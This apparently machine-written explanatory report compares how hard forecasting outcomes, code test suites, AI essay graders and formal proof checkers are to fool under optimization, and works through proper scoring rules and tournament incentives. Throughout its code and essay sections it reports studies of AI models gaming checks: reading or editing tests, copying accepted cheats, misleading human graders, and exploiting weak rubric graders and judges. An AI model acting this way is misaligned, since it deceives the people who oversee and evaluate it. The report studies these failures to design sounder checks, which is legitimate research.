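# Forecasts Checked Against Outcomes: How Hard Are They to Fool?

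## How a forecast is checked, and what it means to fool the check

A forecast is a statement about something that has not happened yet, or whose result nobody knows yet. This report is about forecasts that give probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes before June. Weather services, intelligence agencies, banks and public forecasting websites produce many of them, and language models now do too. Unlike most expert opinion, such a forecast comes with a date when anyone can score it against the outcome.

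That property interests people who train and evaluate AI systems, because they need ways to grade work that they cannot easily judge themselves. The producer is the person or AI system whose work is graded. The checker is whatever supplies the grade: a test suite that runs a program, a teacher or language model that reads an essay, software that verifies a mathematical proof or, for a forecast, the later outcome. To fool a check is to get a higher grade without having more of the quality that the grade should measure. In forecasting, that quality is knowledge of how likely the event is. Whether outcomes are harder to fool than test suites and essay graders depends a good deal on the details of the procedure, so it helps to go through one case slowly.

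### One question, from wording to score

Metaculus is a website that publishes questions about the future and scores the predictions of thousands of forecasters. One of its finished questions is *How many deliveries will Tesla report in the second quarter of 2024?* (2024). The word "report" matters because the number Tesla publishes could in principle differ from the number of cars that reached customers. Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria, the text that determines which events count as which answer, to a legal contract. Two careful readers should agree on what they are predicting. In its guidance, Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question and prefers one about the country's score in a named annual report.

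The Tesla question opened on 14 June 2024 and closed to new forecasts on 30 June, the last day of the quarter. Thirty-six people took part. The answer was a quantity, so each person spread probability over a range of values, and the site combined the results into one crowd forecast. Its midpoint was about 421,500 vehicles. Half of its probability lay between 415,600 and 429,600, and only 1.5% lay above 480,000. The recorded date matters as much as the number, because a forecast entered after the news doesn't test anyone's ability to predict. A forecast is prospective if somebody recorded it before the outcome existed.

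The next step was to wait for the outcome, which took two days in this case. To resolve a question is to settle it once the outcome is known, and the settled answer is called its resolution. The resolution source is the sensor, dataset, news report or committee that provides the answer. Here the source was the company's own quarterly figure, and the question resolved on 2 July at 443,956.

The last step is to score the forecast against the resolution. Yes/no questions are usually scored with the Brier score or the log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes, provided that the report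 does not affect the outcome. The Tesla crowd's forecast missed by some 22,000 vehicles, but Metaculus still gave it two positive scores. The baseline score of 8.7 means that the crowd did slightly better than someone who had spread the probability evenly over the whole range, and the peer score of 24.2 means that it did clearly better than its individual members tended to.

One such result is weak evidence about the forecaster. On a later question, RyanBeck's *What will the total number of Tesla vehicle deliveries be for Q1 2025?* (2025), the Metaculus crowd expected 357,000 and the answer was below 350,000, so the crowd had been too low one year and too high the next. Over many questions, one hopes to find calibration, which means that events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that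 a forecast of 0.7 can be calibrated only in aggregate, because roughly 30% of the events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster rates at 0.7 will not happen.

Much more can change when a question takes months to resolve. *How many total vehicles will Tesla deliver in 2026?* (2026), on the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open, opened on 6 February and runs to the end of the year. In February the crowd gave 31.7% to fewer than 1.6 million vehicles, the range it thought most likely, and 5.2% to the range from 1.76 to 1.84 million. Tesla then reported 358,023 deliveries for the first quarter (Tesla, 2026), 480,126 for the second in its July release and 486,532 for the third in its October release, or 1,324,681 in all. In June analysts expected 1.65 million for the year, and they now expect 1.82 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Tesla Q3 Deliveries Beat Estimates At 486,532 Vehicles,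 Europe Demand Recovers* (2026). For the year's total to stay below 1.6 million, Tesla would have to deliver fewer than 275,319 vehicles in the final quarter, which is fewer than in any quarter since mid-2022.

Forecasters may revise their numbers as such news arrives, but they cannot erase the old ones. According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, forecasters cannot withdraw a forecast, so that nobody can pull one that is about to score badly. The site scores the forecast that stood on each day and averages those scores.

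Question writers also have to plan for problems with the source. Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, ran a contract on how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the second quarter of 2026. Its rules, which Struct's *Will Tesla deliver between 450000 and 475000 vehicles in Q2 2026* reproduces, named Tesla's press page as the source. If Tesla published nothing by 31 August, the market would settle on the lowest range, however many vehicles Tesla had delivered. Good Judgment Open normally uses the first figure released, ignores later revisions and makes the final decision in disputes. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and its administrators annul a question when events have overturned one of its assumptions. Neither kind gets a score. A forecast is therefore always scored from a record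 of the event, which someone or something has to read.

### Accurate checkers and sound ones

Suppose a call centre finds that its most competent staff finish their calls quickest. As long as staff don't know that management is tracking call length, the average is a decent measure of competence. Then management ties bonuses to shorter calls, and staff start to hang up on people with difficult problems. The average falls, but the service gets worse. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. When people turn a measure into a target, it tends to stop measuring what it did before.

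The example separates two properties of a checker. Accuracy on honest outputs is how often it grades correctly when the producer is just doing the work. Soundness under optimization is how well high grades still indicate quality after someone has trained, selected or paid the producer to raise them. Optimization pressure is the strength of that push to raise grades. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and shifts towards those that earned the most reward, applies a lot of it.

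A judge that scores well on accuracy can still be fooled. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained a language model on mathematics problems while a second, smaller model judged whether each answer matched the reference solution. They had first improved the judge, which now recognised 62% of the correct answers that a simple rule-based program had rejected, up from 49%. After about 450 rounds of training against this judge, rewards rose sharply, while grades from a stronger model used as an independent check fell steeply. The model in training had learned to produce answers such as a lone bracket or a long run of gibberish, which the judge could mark as correct.

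The older, less accurate version of the judge survived the same training without any such collapse, but probably by luck. Several kinds of deliberate attack fooled it more than a fifth of the time, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training was too weak to find its flaws. If they are right, a checker can look sound only because nothing has tested it hard enough. Greater accuracy doesn't have to make a judge easier to fool, though. A third judge, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, was more accurate than either and stayed consistent with the referee throughout.

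### Why an outcome looks hard to fool

When the Tesla question opened in June 2024, the quarter still had two weeks to run, so there was no answer to look up, copy or memorise. Forecasters also couldn't argue for a better score. An essay's tone, length or apparent confidence can sway its grader, but a scoring formula uses only the forecaster's probability, or set of probabilities, and the actual outcome. Two forecasts of 20% on the same question get the same score, however carefully each was reasoned.

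Some researchers train models on resolved events for this reason. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes forecasting as broader than mathematics and code, where a program can verify an answer immediately, but says its questions still eventually get a true answer. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, stress that the model does not affect how elections and court rulings turn out. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model 5,120 yes/no questions and news from before a cutoff date, and rewarded its probabilities by the log score. A separate language model, which they did not train, determined the outcomes from later news without seeing the forecasts. Any mistakes it makes add noise to the rewards, but the forecaster has no way to induce them. The judge in the mathematics experiment lacked this protection because it had to read what the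 producer wrote.

The trained model's average Brier score on 293 human-written Metaculus questions was 0.179, compared with 0.247 before training and 0.211 for a related model seven times its size. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, using the Brier score as the reward and letting the model search the web for its own evidence. Calibration improved by 30 to 40%.

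In both projects, however, the events were already over when training began, so only the choice of dates and filters on the news kept the answers from the model. A test on past events whose outcomes the forecaster is not supposed to know is called a backtest, and any information about the outcomes that reaches the forecaster is called leakage. The argument that the answer does not yet exist applies in full only to prospective forecasts, which are made before the event. *FutureWorld* (2026) presents a training system that uses such forecasts. It stores a model's forecasts on open questions, waits for the events, fills in the rewards and only then updates the model. Three openly available AI agents became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

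An outcome is also an unreliable measure of any single forecast. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* notes that the right probability of a six on a fair die is 1/6, but when a six comes up, a forecaster who said it was certain scores better. Over many throws, the forecaster who says 1/6 scores better. In the terms used above, the outcome is inaccurate case by case but hard to manipulate, nearly the reverse of the improved mathematics judge.

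FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, makes the boldest version of the argument. Its *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* presents questions about the future as material for a benchmark that is "impossible to saturate". A benchmark saturates when the best systems all score too close to the maximum to be distinguished. The company had AI agents write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and settle them the following January, and it can repeat the exercise at any time. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe that work in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, where they also call forecasting a "robust and ungameable measure of general intelligence".

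These claims are separate, and the first is safer. There will always be new events, and someone can always ask about harder ones, but an endless supply of questions doesn't make the grading of each one sound. An expert settled 100 of the 1,499 questions by hand and found that the automatic system had got 4 wrong. Two had the wrong answer, and two should have gone unscored because the required data did not exist. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of about 5%, and they observed that one of the models involved tended to accept search snippets at face value. That error rate is respectable for honest outputs, but it doesn't measure soundness, because nobody had trained a forecaster to exploit the errors.

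Human forecasters have been finding ways around the scoring for years, for little more than modest prizes and prestige. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, collected incentives to do this on Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell.

### Where a score can rise without better knowledge

There are five weak points, some in the rules of the contest and others in the world the forecast is about.

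1. The scoring formula or the prize: if only the top few places in a tournament pay, a forecaster may do better by exaggerating than by stating an honest probability that resembles everyone else's.
2. The set of questions: anyone free to choose can improve an average Brier score by skipping uncertain events, including those whose probability they know exactly.
3. The timing of the check: where a "yes" could come within months and a "no" only after five years, a forecaster who cares about this year's ranking gains by overstating the chance of a "yes".
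4. The record of the outcome: a person who can alter the resolution source can turn a wrong forecast into a right one on paper, and the market rules in Solflare's *Tesla deliveries in Q2* bar employees of the source agencies from trading.
5. The event itself: a sales manager who has forecast a good quarter can hurry cars out of the door in its last week, and even a forecaster with no such power may change what people do by publishing a number that they believe.

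## How code tests and essay graders fail under optimization

An outcome could have all five of these weak points and still be a better check than the alternatives. To compare outcomes with test suites, essay graders and formal proof, the strictest check available, it helps to know how much each check costs, how long the result takes, what the producer can alter, and whether more checking closes the gap between the grade and the quality of the work.

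### Code

Suppose somebody asks for a program that sorts lists of numbers. There are infinitely many such lists, so a test suite runs the program on a few dozen and compares the results with the correct ones. If the author was trying to sort lists, a program that sorts those few dozen will probably sort the rest. But a program that merely stores the correct results for the lists in the test suite also passes, and it can't sort anything else. AI agents that write code can often read the tests and sometimes edit them.

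It is hard to count how often they take advantage of this, since a pass looks the same either way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made cheating measurable by altering the tests for tasks from two established benchmarks so that they contradicted the written instructions, for example by changing one expected result. The models were told to follow the written instructions and report any faulty test, so every pass was a cheat. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large open-source projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming puzzles. The cheating rate also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On another version of the LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time under a strict one.

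Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, used 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands on a computer. To each task they added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and software that logged every access. Under the ordinary instructions, five models from 2026 opened the planted files in 23% to 48% of runs. Unclear rules may explain some of that. A note in the folder described the files' purpose but didn't forbid opening them, and in one run Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 volunteered in its final report that it had read them. A general warning against unintended shortcuts lowered the rate to between 12% and 25% for four of the models, but the rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 48% to 60%. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a designer can't forbid a loophole that nobody has noticed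 yet.

They also ran four of their models on the impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench and on EvilGenie, another cheating benchmark. The models cheated 78% to 100% of the time on the impossible tasks, but none exceeded 2% on EvilGenie. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on the impossible tasks. Cheating rates therefore depend on both the model and the setting, and neither the 2% nor the 76% should be assumed to hold in another setting.

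How often an agent cheats depends partly on what it has seen other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and predictions of each one beforehand. (Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting its flaws.) The problems came from ImpossibleBench, and each had one wrong expected result in its tests. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to abort and explain if they couldn't complete the task as written. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. When the file contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in it.

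The label seems to work as permission. When lone agents were told in one sentence that code counts as accepted once it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told. But agents also learn how to pass from a cheat in the file, even when a reviewer has caught it. In one experiment an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

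These figures don't measure how much ordinary code is fraudulent, because every task had a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 worked where it could see an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Still, nobody had trained these models against the tests, and their weights never changed. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.6 Luna one agent at a time would have recorded 7%, a figure useless for predicting how a team would behave after a single mistaken "accepted" verdict.

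Zhong and Vaid studied tests with deliberately planted faults, so *ImpossibleBench* can't show how many existing tests are faulty. An audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives some indication. Three frontier models, with no access to the checking code, were told to pass 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. They succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. An AI judge separated the cheats from honest solutions, and the researchers checked the first 49 of the 409 by hand and found no false positives. Because these agents were trying to cheat, the 22% comes closer than the other figures to measuring soundness.

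Cheating on this scale can make a measurement unreliable. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither number robust.

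Code can also pass its tests without exploiting flaws in them and still be unfit for use. METR (2026) had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written changes to their projects, nearly all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had actually adopted. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise their work after feedback, so newer models given a second attempt might do much better.

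A major advantage of test suites is that people can repair them. A run takes little computing time and usually finishes in seconds or minutes. Developers can keep the tests where the producer has no access to them, so that it can alter only the program. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, although the models also solved fewer of the original, unaltered tasks. GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible tasks also fell, from 54% to 9%, when it could flag a task for human attention and stop. Anyone who finds a gap in a test suite can write a new test and run it on every program already submitted, whereas nobody can rerun an election to check whether a forecast of 70% was lucky.

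More tests narrow the gap but don't close it, because they still check only a sample of the program's behaviour. Tests that run the program also can't measure whether another programmer will be able to read its code. Extra tests can contain errors too. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects are sometimes so strict that they can reject valid fixes, because developers wrote them to confirm one particular fix. It adds that such flaws are easier to detect now than they were a short time ago.

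### Essays and advice

Someone who grades an essay usually has only the text to go on, so all the evidence comes from the essay's writer. If the essay recommends a treatment, the grader can judge whether the reasoning is coherent and whether the facts match what they already know, but can't see whether the patient recovers.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this affects human graders. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Because people are slow, the reward usually comes from an automatic system that imitates their ratings. The researchers used such systems to train small models to write programs and to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer. They then paid 45 people to judge the models' work from before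 and after the training, allowing three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program. The researchers had an answer key for the questions and full test suites for the programs, so they could compare the graders' approval with whether the work was correct.

Approval rose by 6 or 9 percentage points on the passage questions, depending on the stand-in, and by 14 points on the programs, but correctness barely changed. The graders also became worse at spotting errors. In one of the passage experiments, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. For wrong programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%. The graders put in no less effort on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests of their own.

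Those models had 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, and graders with more time might have caught more errors. But the models had learned from an imitation of human judgement, and what they learned worked on people who had played no part in the training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more correct, and their remaining errors misled graders far less often.

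Human graders are also expensive. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for each passage question and up to $9 for each program, which would add up over a training run with many thousands of questions. Developers therefore often use an AI grader, which responds in seconds. They may give it a rubric for each question, which is a list of weighted criteria, to keep its grading consistent. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

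Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this way on medical and science questions, using a weak grader in some runs and a strong one in others. A panel of three frontier models not used in the training graded the same answers with the same rubrics. On medical answers the model wrote before this training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of the criteria and the strong one on 92%.

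During training it became a large one. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The more accurate grader was also harder to fool here, unlike the improved mathematics judge that Huang and colleagues tested. The problem was not visible in the weak grader's own scores, which kept rising almost to the end of training, well after the panel's scores had peaked. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the same pattern in another experiment, in which the training grader's scores kept improving while those of a stronger grader from a different model family rose and then fell.

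Mahmoud and colleagues also had the panel compare answers from before and after training with the strong grader, and even here the preference depended on the rubric. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the medical questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

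The rubrics are a likely reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% went to checking whether its claims were true or whether it avoided what it should leave out. Even a more careful grader can't deduct points for faults the rubric doesn't list. The panel may have been wrong when it judged without the rubric, since its members are also AI models and may share the graders' blind spots. With a forecast, the outcome would eventually settle the disagreement.

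A text doesn't change, so people can at least grade it again. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used a keyword filter to find answers with signs of one known trick. The original AI grader had given these answers an average of 0.83, but they averaged 0.42 when regraded with instructions not to reward the trick. Regrading can therefore correct much of the error, provided somebody has noticed what to look for.

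### Formal proof

A program checks a formal proof, so no reader has to be persuaded. The author writes the claim and each step in a precise language such as that of Lean, a proof checker popular with mathematicians, and the program confirms that every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Tone and length make no difference. A proof about the sorting program can cover every possible list, while the test suite tried only a few dozen. Checking usually takes seconds or minutes, although writing a formal proof can be far more work than writing an informal one. The small core program that does the checking could have a bug, but a second, independently written checker guards against that. Apart from such bugs, a model that trains against the checker can raise its score only by producing more valid proofs.

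Not all software that grades proofs is this reliable. The technology site tbreak describes an experiment in which a swarm of AI agents worked through problems under an automatic grader. The agents genuinely solved 37 problems before one agent's exploit spread through a shared library and helped the swarm clear the remaining 34 with fake proofs in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

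A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. Suppose the formal statement about the sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list provably satisfies that requirement. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input. Other mistakes are harder to spot. In Lean, 3 minus 5 is 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (whole numbers from zero upwards), and dividing by zero also gives 0 by convention. A formula can therefore look exactly like the one in a textbook and mean something else. If the assumptions in a statement contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them. The checker correctly accepts proofs of all these statements, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows.

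Running the checker again doesn't help with this, but having more people read the statement does. That is much less work than reading the proof, although readers also have to go through any new definitions the statement depends on. Writing the statement is similar to writing resolution criteria for a forecasting question. If people fix it in advance, whoever produces the proof can change only the proof. But an AI system that also translates the claim into formal language controls part of the standard it is graded against, and training that rewards finished proofs will favour translations that are easy to prove.

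## Scoring rules and when they reward honest probabilities

The scoring formula is the part of a forecasting check most like a proof checker, because it is a fixed rule that the forecaster can't edit, and anyone can work out in advance which report earns the best expected score. For the Brier and log scores, that report is the forecaster's honest probability. But honesty is the best strategy only if the forecaster wants the best expected score, and a website, contest organiser or training algorithm can change that goal while still using one of these formulas.

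### Why the honest report is best

Let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the one it reports, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two scores are then:

- Brier score: (q − y)², where lower is better
- Log score: y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q), where higher is better

One of the two terms in the log score is always zero.

Under the Brier score, the forecaster expects to lose (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p. On average that comes to

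p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on the report q, so the forecaster can't change it by reporting a different probability. The other term is a square, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 expects an average penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Reporting 1 still gets the better score seven times in ten, because it has no penalty when the event happens, while the honest report has a penalty of 0.09. It does worse on average only because its penalty is 1 the other three times, compared with 0.49 for the honest report.

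Some reasonable-looking formulas do not reward honest probabilities. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a teaching note, lists the absolute loss, which is the distance between the report and the outcome, alongside the Brier score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected absolute loss of 0.42 when reporting 0.7 and 0.30 when reporting 1, so the best policy is to round every forecast to 0 or 1.

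The log score also rewards honesty, because the expected score of someone who believes p and reports q, p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q), is highest at q = p. With natural logarithms and a belief of 0.7, the expected score is −0.61 for the honest report and −0.76 for a report of 0.9. For a report of 1 it is minus infinity, because there is a 30% chance that the score is the logarithm of zero. The log and Brier scores differ most at such extremes. Someone who believes an event has a 1% chance and reports 0 worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001, but their expected log score falls to minus infinity. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if the honest report has a better expected score than any other, and infinitely many formulas meet this definition.

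A proper score also rewards knowledge. A forecaster who can only say 50% expects a Brier score of 0.25. If research would move that forecast to either 90% or 10%, the expected score improves to 0.09. Whether the improvement is worth the trouble depends on the stakes. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that his 1956 paper had addressed how to pay a weatherman based on his stated probabilities and the weather that followed. The payment has to make him state his real probabilities, and it should also make him run the experiments the buyer would have run, even though he bears their cost. McCarthy's solution to the second, harder problem amounts to selling the weatherman the buyer's whole business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. A proper score with small stakes can therefore get an honest answer from someone who has barely looked into the question.

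The proof assumes that the forecaster wants the best expected score, doesn't care about any other consequences of the report and, like the weatherman, can't affect the outcome.

### Averages and prizes that change the best report

Good Judgment Open's practice of averaging daily scores seems harmless, but Sempere and Lawsen prove that it can make a dishonest report the best one. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. If it doesn't happen then, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves as "no". If the event does happen, the forecast from those two weeks makes up the forecaster's entire score. Otherwise it makes up only 2/52 of it. An early forecast that is too high therefore costs very little, and the best report for someone who believes 10% is 74%. For a 1% chance that would settle on the first day of a two-year question, the same calculation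 gives 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, apparently because they entered 1 instead of 0.01.)

They found a similar pattern on a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. The crowd's early probabilities were too high, though they doubt that anyone inflated them deliberately. The site could fix the formula by dividing by the question's planned length instead of its actual length. The first two weeks would then count for 2/52 whether or not the question closed early, and honest probabilities would again earn the best expected score.

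A prize for finishing first undermines honest forecasting even when the scoring rule rewards honesty, because a forecaster who wants to win no longer aims for the best expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, who believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance. If both are honest, the one who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it does happen, which raises her estimated chance of the prize to 80% and worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.0225.

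People do this in practice. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, to forecast the games of a college basketball tournament. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Rankings can also discourage forecasters from helping rivals. One of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they commented less in tournaments with prize money because sharing what they knew could hurt their own result.

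Distorting forecasts helps less when a tournament has enough unrelated questions for luck to average out. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which a forecaster who knew the true odds competed against 30 others. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one forecast, and 17.3% when distorting two. In tournaments with more than about ten questions, distorting a single forecast helped much less.

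More questions don't help if the answers depend on the same event. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a system asked in September 2024 to forecast American politics and economics for 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election in November. An honest forecaster works out each probability under a Republican win and a Democratic win, then averages the two. A gambler picks a winner and answers every question as if the result were already known. If the guess is right, all the gambler's forecasts improve.

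Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads two times in three or one time in three, and forecasters predict a long series of flips of the second coin. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and earns a log score of −0.69 per flip. A gambler who always says 67% earns −0.64 per flip if the hidden coin favoured heads and −0.87 if it didn't. The gambler's expected score is therefore about −0.75, which is worse than the honest forecaster's, as expected under a proper scoring rule. Yet over a long series the gambler beats the honest forecaster about half the time. If a second gambler always says 33%, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster.

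Developers who test many AI models and keep the one with the best score can end up rewarding a lucky bet, even if no model gambles on purpose. A model that happened to lean towards the eventual president could outrank a better-calibrated one. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several periods with different starting dates, so that any one election is still unknown in only one of them. When they wrote, it was unclear whether language models made such bets, since the models' answers to related questions were often inconsistent.

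A contest organiser can also choose the winner by lottery, giving forecasters with better scores a better chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues propose this because they prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly the best policy in every situation. With two forecasters, each starts with a chance of one half, then the one with the better Brier score gains half the difference between their scores and the other loses the same amount. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% then expects to win 50.5% of the time if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 95%. Honesty again gives her the better chance, but the prize is close to a coin toss. The organiser can instead hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win. But this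 version guarantees honesty only when news about one event wouldn't change anybody's forecast of another. That condition fails when, for example, an election affects hundreds of questions.

### Rewards that pay for guessing or for wrong answers

Reinforcement learning looks like a better fit for the proof, because the algorithm tries to raise a model's average reward, not to finish first. But the usual reward for training models to reason, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, does not ensure that an honest answer earns the most. "I don't know" always earns 0, while a wild guess earns at least that and might earn 1. Stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so training does nothing to correct a model that claims certainty.

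Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model answered 63% of the questions correctly. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, was 0.37, the same as if it had claimed certainty every time. On six other sets of questions, its calibration was worse than before training.

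An obvious repair, having the model state a confidence q with its answer and scoring q with the Brier formula, makes things worse on its own because the model chooses its answer and therefore the event that its probability is about. A model that wrongly answers "a teapot" to every question and gives that answer a 0% chance of being right has a perfect Brier score, while an honest model with a 50% chance of being right loses 0.25.

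Damani and colleagues therefore kept the point for a correct answer and subtracted the Brier loss from it. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

p² − (p − q)²

For any given answer, the expected score is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right. The expected score is then p², so among honestly rated answers, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected score. The paper proves both results in one theorem, and the same argument works for other scores with a bounded penalty if the designer weights them suitably.

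A reward that combines correctness with the log score can favor a deliberately wrong answer, because the log score's penalties have no limit. Suppose the reward is one point for a correct answer plus the log score of the stated confidence. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, then earns −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0. Even with honest confidence, an answer needs about a 65% chance of being right to earn more than the deliberately wrong one. The log score is still proper, since the model earns the most on average by stating its true confidence in whichever answer it gives.

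With Damani and colleagues' combined reward, the model got 62.1% of the answers right, nearly as many as before, and its calibration error fell to 0.03. On the six other sets of questions, its calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone. This kind of overconfidence comes from a flaw in the reward, and a better reward removes much of it.

### Failures that survive a correct reward

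The theorem identifies the best answer a model could give, but training may not find it. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. One reward they tried, which they call the Brier score, has the same formula as Damani and colleagues' combined reward. The model trained with this reward answered "Unknown", with confidence near zero, about 40% of the time.

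The small reward for unlikely guesses may explain this. An honest guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.1², or 0.01, while "Unknown" at zero confidence earns 0. The guess is better, as the theorem requires, but the difference is too small to affect training much. Chandak and colleagues think this discouraged the model from trying out answers to hard questions. They added a point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11 without changing the best confidence to state. The model then answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time and got more questions right, and its Brier score on the validation questions was as good as before. When they rewarded correctness alone, the model's probabilities scored worse than if it had reported zero confidence every time.

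On a yes/no question, the model can't choose an easier event, so the Brier score alone is a sound reward. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used it to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. Their first attempt produced forecasts below 10% or above 90% on 39.3% of the test questions, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model judged this extremely unlikely and answered 0.

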